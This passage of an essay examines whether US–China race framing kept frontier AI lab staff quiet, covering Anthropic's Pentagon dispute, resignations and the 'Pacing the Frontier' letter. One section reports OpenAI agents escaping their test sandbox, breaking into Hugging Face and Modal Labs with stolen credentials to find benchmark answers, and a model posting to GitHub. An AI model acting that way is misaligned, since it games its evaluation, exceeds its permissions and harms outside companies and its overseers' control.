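The Chinese guests' remarks were fairly mild. In the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Zeng says nobody has scientific evidence of a way to keep superintelligence safe. Xue calls the story of a US–China race inaccurate and proposes joint work on safety standards. He also says China's own AI regulatory system has weaknesses.

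Some of the criticism was about policy. A *Washington Post* editorial called Sanders's hopes for cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, had earlier called Sanders's proposed moratorium on new data centres "idiocy" and warned that it would give China an edge. In July, David Sacks similarly cited the performance of a Chinese model, Kimi K3, to argue that American regulation could give Chinese developers an opening. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a reply to Anthropic, which had recently proposed letting the government block models that failed safety tests.

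A critic can answer such arguments with evidence about how much a rule would cost or how far ahead the United States is. Questions about the critic's loyalty are much harder to answer, because no fact about AI will settle them.

The accusations don't seem to have silenced Sanders. He told reporters that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American and Chinese scientists could too, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). In a statement from his office on 11 May, he welcomed the news that the two governments planned to discuss AI's risks that week. By November, Bessent himself was describing a dialogue with Beijing on AI safety. Official talks differ from inviting Chinese experts to address Congress, but both are based on the idea that the two countries have something to discuss.

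A lab employee has no Senate seat or press office, so the same accusation could do her more harm. But critics have mostly accused lab employees of other things. When 1,134 people at AI companies asked in July for a way to slow AI down, opponents accused them of bad faith and of trying to shut out competitors, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Sacks and others accused Coxon of working with nonprofit groups hostile to the industry. Leavy called Amodei's slowdown plan a gift to China, but he was describing its likely effect and did not say that Amodei wanted China to win.

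It is therefore well documented that people who favour cooperation with China may face questions about their loyalty. The claim that lab staff keep quiet to avoid such questions is an inference. It is most plausible for staff who want to say that the United States should negotiate a slowdown with Beijing, and much less plausible for staff who want to report a botched safety test.

### The supply-chain designation

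Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over the company's contract terms, which barred the military from using Claude to wage "lethal autonomous warfare" or carry out mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defence Secretary Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", and in February he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented "a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the appeals court's opinion, which gives these dates.

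Anthropic's lawyer told the court that the government usually reserves the supply-risk label for companies from countries it regards as adversaries, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

Anthropic (2026) explained in its court brief that the Pentagon had made two designations under different laws. The company challenged them in separate courts and got opposite results.

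| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | Federal appeals court, by two votes to one |
| Law behind the designation | A military procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Result | Struck down | Upheld |
| Main reason | The government had retaliated against the company for its speech | The Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk |

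Lin wrote that the government could not impose sweeping penalties "based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). She also found that the Pentagon had denied the company due process. She said national security was not a "blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", as quoted in The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. Her ruling still allowed the Pentagon to lawfully choose another supplier, according to MeriTalk.

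The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gives a different account, in which the Pentagon excluded Claude after Anthropic refused to relax its contractual prohibitions. The headline of a Reason legal blog post, *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), also attributes the designation to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms rather than to its speech.

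If both rulings stand, the government may not punish a company for criticising its use of AI, but it may exclude a company that won't accept its terms. Criticism and refusal are hard to separate in practice, because a company that refuses a contract on ethical grounds usually says why. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision would leave American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

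It is unclear how much this dispute had to do with China. Neither of the uses that Anthropic prohibited concerned China, and the company's tough position on China didn't protect it, even though it had been among the strongest supporters of chip controls. Rivalry may have made the Pentagon less patient, since Hegseth had already said that moving too slowly on military AI was riskier than imperfect alignment. But this explanation is an inference about his motives, and a defence secretary might want unrestricted use of a product he was paying for even if the United States had no serious rival.

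The designation also punished a company, not any individual employee. An employee might conclude that a careless remark could lose her employer a government contract, or managers might ask staff to be more discreet. Both are plausible, but the court cases don't document either. Some staff did speak up in the litigation. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic even though their employers compete with it.

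### Staff from abroad

The US government's brief ban on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 cut off foreign nationals' access to both. US export rules generally treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national in the US as an export to that person's home country. Such an order can therefore affect a company's own engineers as well as its customers.

This order may have covered Anthropic's employees, but that is unconfirmed. If it did, an Indian or Canadian researcher could have lost access to a model she had helped build. If it covered only customers, it is much weaker evidence of a risk to staff. The ban was about cybersecurity, not punishing dissent. It might still have made foreign researchers want to avoid the government's attention, but that is a guess.

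Some of the extra risk for foreign staff is unrelated to the US–China race. A researcher on an employer-sponsored work visa who resigns in protest generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the country. This deadline would discourage a French citizen as much as a Chinese one.

The clearest personal account of the framing's effect comes from Yao Shunyu, a physicist who studied at Tsinghua and Stanford. He joined Anthropic in October 2024 and resigned the following September. In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) attributes about 40% of his decision to leave to the company's "anti-china statements", especially an announcement that called China an "adversarial nation". He thought most of his colleagues would disagree with that description, but he didn't see a way to stay. He wrote that he could not explain the other 60% because most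 of it involved internal information.

Yao's account links his resignation to race framing. He named the statement that bothered him and said roughly how much it mattered. He is a poor example of a safety researcher, though, because he worked mostly on improving capabilities at Anthropic, according to his website. He also stayed in frontier AI, joining Google DeepMind ten days later. He still recommended Anthropic as one of the best places for a physicist to start in AI.

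Yao publicly criticised Anthropic over China within weeks of leaving, withholding only what was confidential. But his departure left the company with one fewer person to object the next time it described China as an adversary. If others leave for the same reason, Anthropic's staff may come to agree with its position on China without anyone having been persuaded or silenced.

### When the warning is about China

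Leopold Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had written an internal memo at OpenAI arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. He said he shared the memo with some board members after a serious security incident, and that the human resources department then gave him a formal warning and told him it was racist and unconstructive to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party.

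OpenAI dismissed him for allegedly leaking information. He said that he had removed anything sensitive from a document about preparing for AGI before asking three outside researchers for comments, and that this was normal practice at the company. He also said he was told that the security memo was a major reason he was fired rather than given another warning. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

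This is one side of a dispute, told by a man who was about to become known for an essay on the Chinese threat. Even so, his account is specific, and OpenAI did not deny that he had raised security concerns. The reprimand he describes would be an example of the opposite pressure, in which a manager treats suspicion of China as prejudice. But he may equally have been reprimanded for going over his managers' heads to the board, which most companies would object to regardless of what the memo said.

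Race framing can also make some criticism easier. A researcher who says her lab couldn't stop Chinese spies is criticising her employer, but nobody in Washington is likely to call her disloyal. If she says the lab should slow down, she has to explain why China wouldn't benefit. So race framing probably affects what staff criticise as well as how much, favouring complaints about theft over complaints about speed.

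### Reasons for not backing a ban

In 2025, critics of the labs urged safety-minded employees to say publicly that they would support a ban on building superintelligence. Several employees explained in an online discussion why they would not, or would do so only with reservations.

A safety researcher at Google DeepMind thought a ban was politically unrealistic and would probably be badly implemented. The researcher also doubted that alignment was hard enough to require one. A public statement would either go unnoticed and achieve nothing, or annoy people inside the lab and make it harder to influence the company.

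An OpenAI employee who was happy to work on capabilities gave different reasons. The employee thought superintelligence was very much worth worrying about, but that the chance of it killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades was tiny. They also thought a pause would deprive people of AI's benefits and let unused computing power accumulate, so that progress might be sudden once the pause ended. They said they would support a ban limited to dangerous kinds of superintelligence.

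An Anthropic employee who worked on capabilities came much closer to supporting a ban. They thought a worldwide moratorium lasting decades would be much better than the present situation, and regularly said so inside the company with few social consequences. They stayed because they wanted Anthropic to have more influence. They would probably have quit if many people at other labs had felt the same way, but they didn't think enough of them did.

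None of these explanations mentions China. The Anthropic employee's reasoning is the closest to the race argument, since it depends on what rivals would do, but those rivals could just as well be OpenAI or Google. China may be part of why the DeepMind researcher considered a ban unrealistic, because a worldwide ban would need Beijing's agreement. But the researcher didn't say so, and American politics alone could make someone pessimistic about a ban.

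Most of what they described was ordinary corporate caution. The DeepMind researcher believed that large companies let employees talk to journalists only if they trust them not to produce damaging headlines. Press offices often insist on the right to edit podcast interviews. An employee who kept telling podcast audiences that the whole industry should stop would probably lose permission to appear, and might be fired for continuing without it. One critic replied that if a researcher could keep her job only by hiding such a view, she should consider resigning and saying why.

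These explanations come from a few people who were willing to discuss the question in public, so they may not be typical. Someone afraid of being called a Chinese sympathiser would have had good reason to stay out of the discussion.

### Why silence is hard to observe

Anonymous signatures are the closest thing to direct evidence of people keeping their views private. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), an unofficial copy of the signatory list for the July letter, lists 867 people who gave their names and 267 who did not. Nearly a quarter of the signers agreed with the statement but didn't want the public to know it. They may have feared their managers, online abuse or visa trouble, but the list doesn't show which.

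It is even harder to know why other people didn't sign. Some disagreed with the letter, some never saw it, and others may have agreed but thought even an anonymous signature was too risky. The named signatures are little evidence of courage either, because an Anthropic employee who added her name was agreeing with her chief executive, who had also signed. Finding out whether staff feel free to contradict their employers would require a statement that the employers opposed.

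Yao believed that most of his colleagues disagreed with calling China an adversarial nation. If he was right, many people at Anthropic objected to a public statement by their company, and very few said so in public. They may have been afraid to, but they could also have complained internally, or have considered the wording a minor fault in a company they otherwise admired.

A confidential survey of the July letter's signatories could test part of this. Whoever runs it could ask those who withheld their names what they were afraid of, and compare Chinese nationals with other foreigners on similar visas. If the Chinese nationals were much more likely to have signed anonymously, visas alone could not explain the difference, and fear of suspicion over China would be a much more likely cause. The survey would still miss anyone who was too afraid to sign at all.

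## What staff have said in public, 2024–2026

Some frontier lab staff have kept quiet, but since 2024 other current and former employees have published many resignation statements, essays and open letters, often about racing. They mention China much less than officials do, and hardly any argue that the United States has to beat it.

### Warnings from OpenAI's former staff

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter titled "A Right to Warn". They argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking. They asked the companies to drop agreements that ban criticism over risks and to support "a culture of open criticism". Six of the 13 signed anonymously, according to The Hill. They objected to contracts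 that a lab could use even if it had no foreign competitors.

William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, wrote about racing itself that year. Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, says you are racing when you do something that would otherwise be bad because it helps you win, and you think your victory would be better for the world than your rival's. He doesn't rule this out, but he sets conditions:

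- Decide in advance what would make you stop, such as a big enough lead, and have a plan for stopping.
- Keep checking how close the race really is.
- Weigh the harm of a rival's victory against the risks of racing.
- Seriously try the alternatives, including diplomacy, even if they seem unlikely to work.

A lab that met its conditions for stopping could stay open, working on products and making its existing models more reliable.

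Saunders applied these rules to China. He wrote that anyone who wants to race China should follow what it is actually building, such as its data centres, and not rely on "maybe China could be scary". He admitted that he was afraid of an authoritarian state developing dangerous technology, but he was more afraid that racing would lead both sides to escalate and cut corners on safety.

His account of leaving OpenAI also shows one reason a safety researcher might hold back criticism: loyalty to colleagues. He had proposed ideas to the people in charge and felt ignored, and he saw no serious attempt to meet anything like his conditions for racing. He still planned to leave mostly quietly, because he didn't want to cause problems for colleagues who thought it was worth staying. He changed his mind when OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it.

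Steven Adler, another OpenAI safety researcher, announced on 27 January 2025 that he had left after four years. He called a race to AGI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside". Even if one lab wanted to be responsible, he wrote, others could cut corners to catch up, which "pushes all to speed up". He named no country in these remarks. In *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, Nolan (2025) connected the remarks to the contest with China, partly because DeepSeek's new model had alarmed American investors the same day.

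Altman responded to DeepSeek that day by saying OpenAI would bring forward some of its releases. By his account, then, a Chinese competitor did make an American lab hurry. But he welcomed DeepSeek as "a new competitor", and he might well have said the same about an American company with an equally good model.

### Backing a rival against the Pentagon

In February 2026, while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on military use, employees of Google and OpenAI took Anthropic's side in an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They accused the Pentagon of trying to split the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and asked their own leaders to refuse to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. More than 160 people from Google and 40 from OpenAI had signed by the evening of 26 February, some anonymously,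 according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The total later reached nearly 900.

OpenAI's leaders did not do what these employees asked. Hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, apparently on terms that Anthropic had rejected. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal.

On 9 March, more than 30 OpenAI and Google employees, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed the court brief in support of Anthropic. They argued that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's "industrial and scientific competitiveness" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*) and that the blacklisting "chills professional debate" about the risks and benefits of frontier AI (quoted in *OpenAI and Google Workers File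 Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic*). They were using American competitiveness to defend a company that had said no to the military. That may have been more a legal tactic than a conviction, but it shows that critics can use the language of the race too.

These protests are fairly strong evidence that national security arguments don't silence everyone. The signatories contradicted the Pentagon during a dispute, and the OpenAI staff among them wanted something their employer then declined to do. But they were protesting how the military would use AI, which is different from asking to slow its development.

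### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark OpenAI was testing them on. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable research model. They escaped their sandbox, a closed test environment, found a previously unknown flaw that gave them internet access, and broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and other exploits.

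*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. The agents also broke into a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A day earlier, OpenAI had described a separate incident in which a pre-release model escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

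Altman said it was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI shut the research model down. Several outside experts thought the attack might have reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's own safety policy, at which the company has promised to pause development until it has better controls. OpenAI did not confirm this. Saunders and several colleagues had argued about the same policy while OpenAI was drafting it, and won a promise not to release models at the policy's two highest risk levels unless the company could reduce the risk.

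The attack made the danger of an accident much easier to imagine, and no Chinese lab was involved. Seven days later, employees of the frontier labs published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement about AI systems taking over AI research. Anthropic had warned about this in June, when it disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. The attack probably didn't start the project, since it would be hard to write a statement and collect more than a thousand signatures at rival companies in a week, but it must have made people more willing to sign. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called the attack "a clear and undeniable warning sign".

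### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

The signatories say that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They say society may therefore need "the option to buy time". But "each company—and country" is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to coordinate a slowdown across the whole frontier. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

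The signatories accept a premise of the race argument, that whoever slows down alone will lose ground. They conclude that everyone needs a way to slow down at the same time, while officials such as Bessent conclude that the United States can't slow down.

The premise also explains why they don't ask any lab to delay a model or the United States to pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one.

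The signatories need an international effort because of developers in other countries, which in practice mostly means China, although the statement never names it. If rivalry between American labs were the only problem, they could have asked Congress for a federal law. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI who signed, says in a comment that he thinks coordination between American labs is feasible and might even be straightforward, and that he sees an arms race with China as the much larger threat.

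Some signatories still wanted to start with domestic measures. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI asked for more openness about how American labs train their most advanced models and use them internally, because voters and officials can't decide on the pace of AI without that information. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately.

The statement doesn't describe the tools. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, thought they would have to include rigorous tests of frontier systems with results others could verify, and warned that nobody could safely invent such a testing system during a crisis. The policy researcher Tim Fist suggested starting with the government's ability to monitor AI development and with better enforcement of chip controls. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz agrees with both but warns against stopping there, because diplomacy takes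 time. Chip controls without diplomacy would only continue Washington's existing policy.

Nate Soares of MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the danger of superintelligence, accused the signatories of "softpedaling". He wanted them to say that society might need the option to *stop* before automated research got out of control. Mowshowitz also preferred that wording, but thought the word "stop" would have deterred many people from signing.

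### Who signed

The statement had 1,134 signatures when it came out on 28 July and 1,224 by the next day. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 on 2 August. The senior signatories included Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, also signed, as did Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to run his own lab.

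| Employer | Signatures on the first day | Rough share of staff | Where the leaders stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% | The chief executive signed and the company endorsed the statement |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% | The chief scientist signed and the company endorsed the statement |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% of DeepMind | DeepMind's chief executive had supported being able to slow down |
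| Meta | 62 | No estimate | The chief scientist signed, but the chief executive disagreed |

The first-day figures come from akrolsmir. The shares are estimates that Mowshowitz quotes, based on slightly later counts and LinkedIn's figures for each company's size.

Signing was most common at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed. Employees there may have felt safer signing, but Anthropic also attracts people who worry about AI, so the pattern is only weak evidence that his signature made a difference. The closest thing to a test of whether staff would sign something their boss disliked came at Meta. On the day the statement came out, Zuckerberg published a newspaper article against leaving superintelligence in the hands of a few organisations. He was surprised to find the debate "so filled with doom", according to Semafor. Zhao and dozens of other Meta employees had therefore put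 themselves publicly at odds with their chief executive, though they may not have known his article was coming, and he didn't answer their request point by point.

### How the signatories talk about the race

Seventy of the first 1,134 signatories left a public comment. Only three of those comments named China, and none of the three said that China must not win. Jeff Klingner and Michael Thiessen, both engineers at Google, mentioned it as a possible partner. Klingner thought coordination would become possible once people in each country realised that people in the other also wanted to slow down. Alex Zhao feared that the contest with China would lead governments to take terrible risks.

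More than a dozen other comments describe a race or competitive pressure without naming any rival country. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race", that nobody was willing to stop alone, and that survival therefore depended on slowing down together.

Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, feared an international race to the bottom that "no nation will win". Carroll wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. OpenAI had not endorsed either measure.

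Christian Ryan of Anthropic sounded closer to the traditional American view. Writing as a foreign national, Ryan called a US-supported effort essential to "the liberties of the free world" and to everyone's prosperity. At least one foreign employee was therefore willing to sign by name and mention being foreign, though praising American leadership is unlikely to cause anyone trouble with the US government.

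Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, came closest to making the race argument. Moore supported building the tools but thought the United States should keep its advantage and not slow down while its competitors advanced.

### Silenced, or steered?

The comments make it unlikely that race framing has silenced safety-motivated staff in general. Swante Scholz of Google wrote under his own name that he worried his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called what the industry was doing "insane and suicidal", especially without international rules. Both comments are much harsher than anything in the shared text.

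More plausibly, the framing limited what they asked for together. Anthropic and OpenAI could endorse the statement without changing their plans, because it required nothing of them. Altman told reporters on 29 July that OpenAI researchers had helped to shape it, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), but Axios' article on the labs' prisoner's dilemma attributes that help to OpenAI itself. It would be useful to know which is right, because researchers acting on their own might have added things that management disliked, while a company involved in the drafting could have kept such additions out.

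Altman had his own reasons to like the result. Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* that in May 2025 he had urged senators not to let ill-considered regulation slow American AI down. By July 2026 he wanted the government to have the tools for pacing and to decide whether to use them, which would let OpenAI keep going at full speed until Washington acted. On the same trip, his main topic with the administration was a preview of OpenAI's most powerful model yet.

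Staff and leaders can agree without either having influenced the other. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said he signed the letter because a coordinated slowdown would be hard and needed preparation, which is a sensible reason regardless of what his employer thought. The organisers also wanted as many signatures as possible, and a modest request gets more of them. One reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter was less charitable, arguing that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management and that this one was aimed at the government.

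It is also unclear how much of the limit came from China. The part of the premise that mattered most to each employer was that no *company* could slow down alone, and competition between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is enough to explain that even without China. Only the drafts, or an account from someone who wrote them, could show whether anyone had proposed a purely American slowdown and dropped it because of China.

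### After the letter

Jacob Coxon signed on the first day. Six weeks later he resigned from Anthropic and gave a public warning that went well beyond what he had signed. Two days before the resignation, Pachocki wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has understood the stakes, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. On the day Coxon resigned, Bessent gave the usual reply that "the Chinese won't pause".

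Endorsing the statement committed the companies to little in their lobbying. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Such audits are one of the more obvious ways to check whether a lab has slowed down, and a state can require them without an agreement with China.

In their joint letter in July, staff had asked for the option to slow down later. By mid-September, Amodei and several rival chief executives had gone further and wanted to slow down soon. The letter may have helped persuade them by showing how many of their researchers were worried. But the attack on Hugging Face was one of Amodei's reasons, so leaders and staff may simply have been reacting to the same events.

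The international effort made less progress. By early December, the US government's closest step was Bessent's dialogue with Beijing, which committed neither side to slowing down. Anthropic, meanwhile, had delayed a training run by six weeks without waiting for either government or its competitors. The signatories could have asked labs in July for small unilateral delays like this one.
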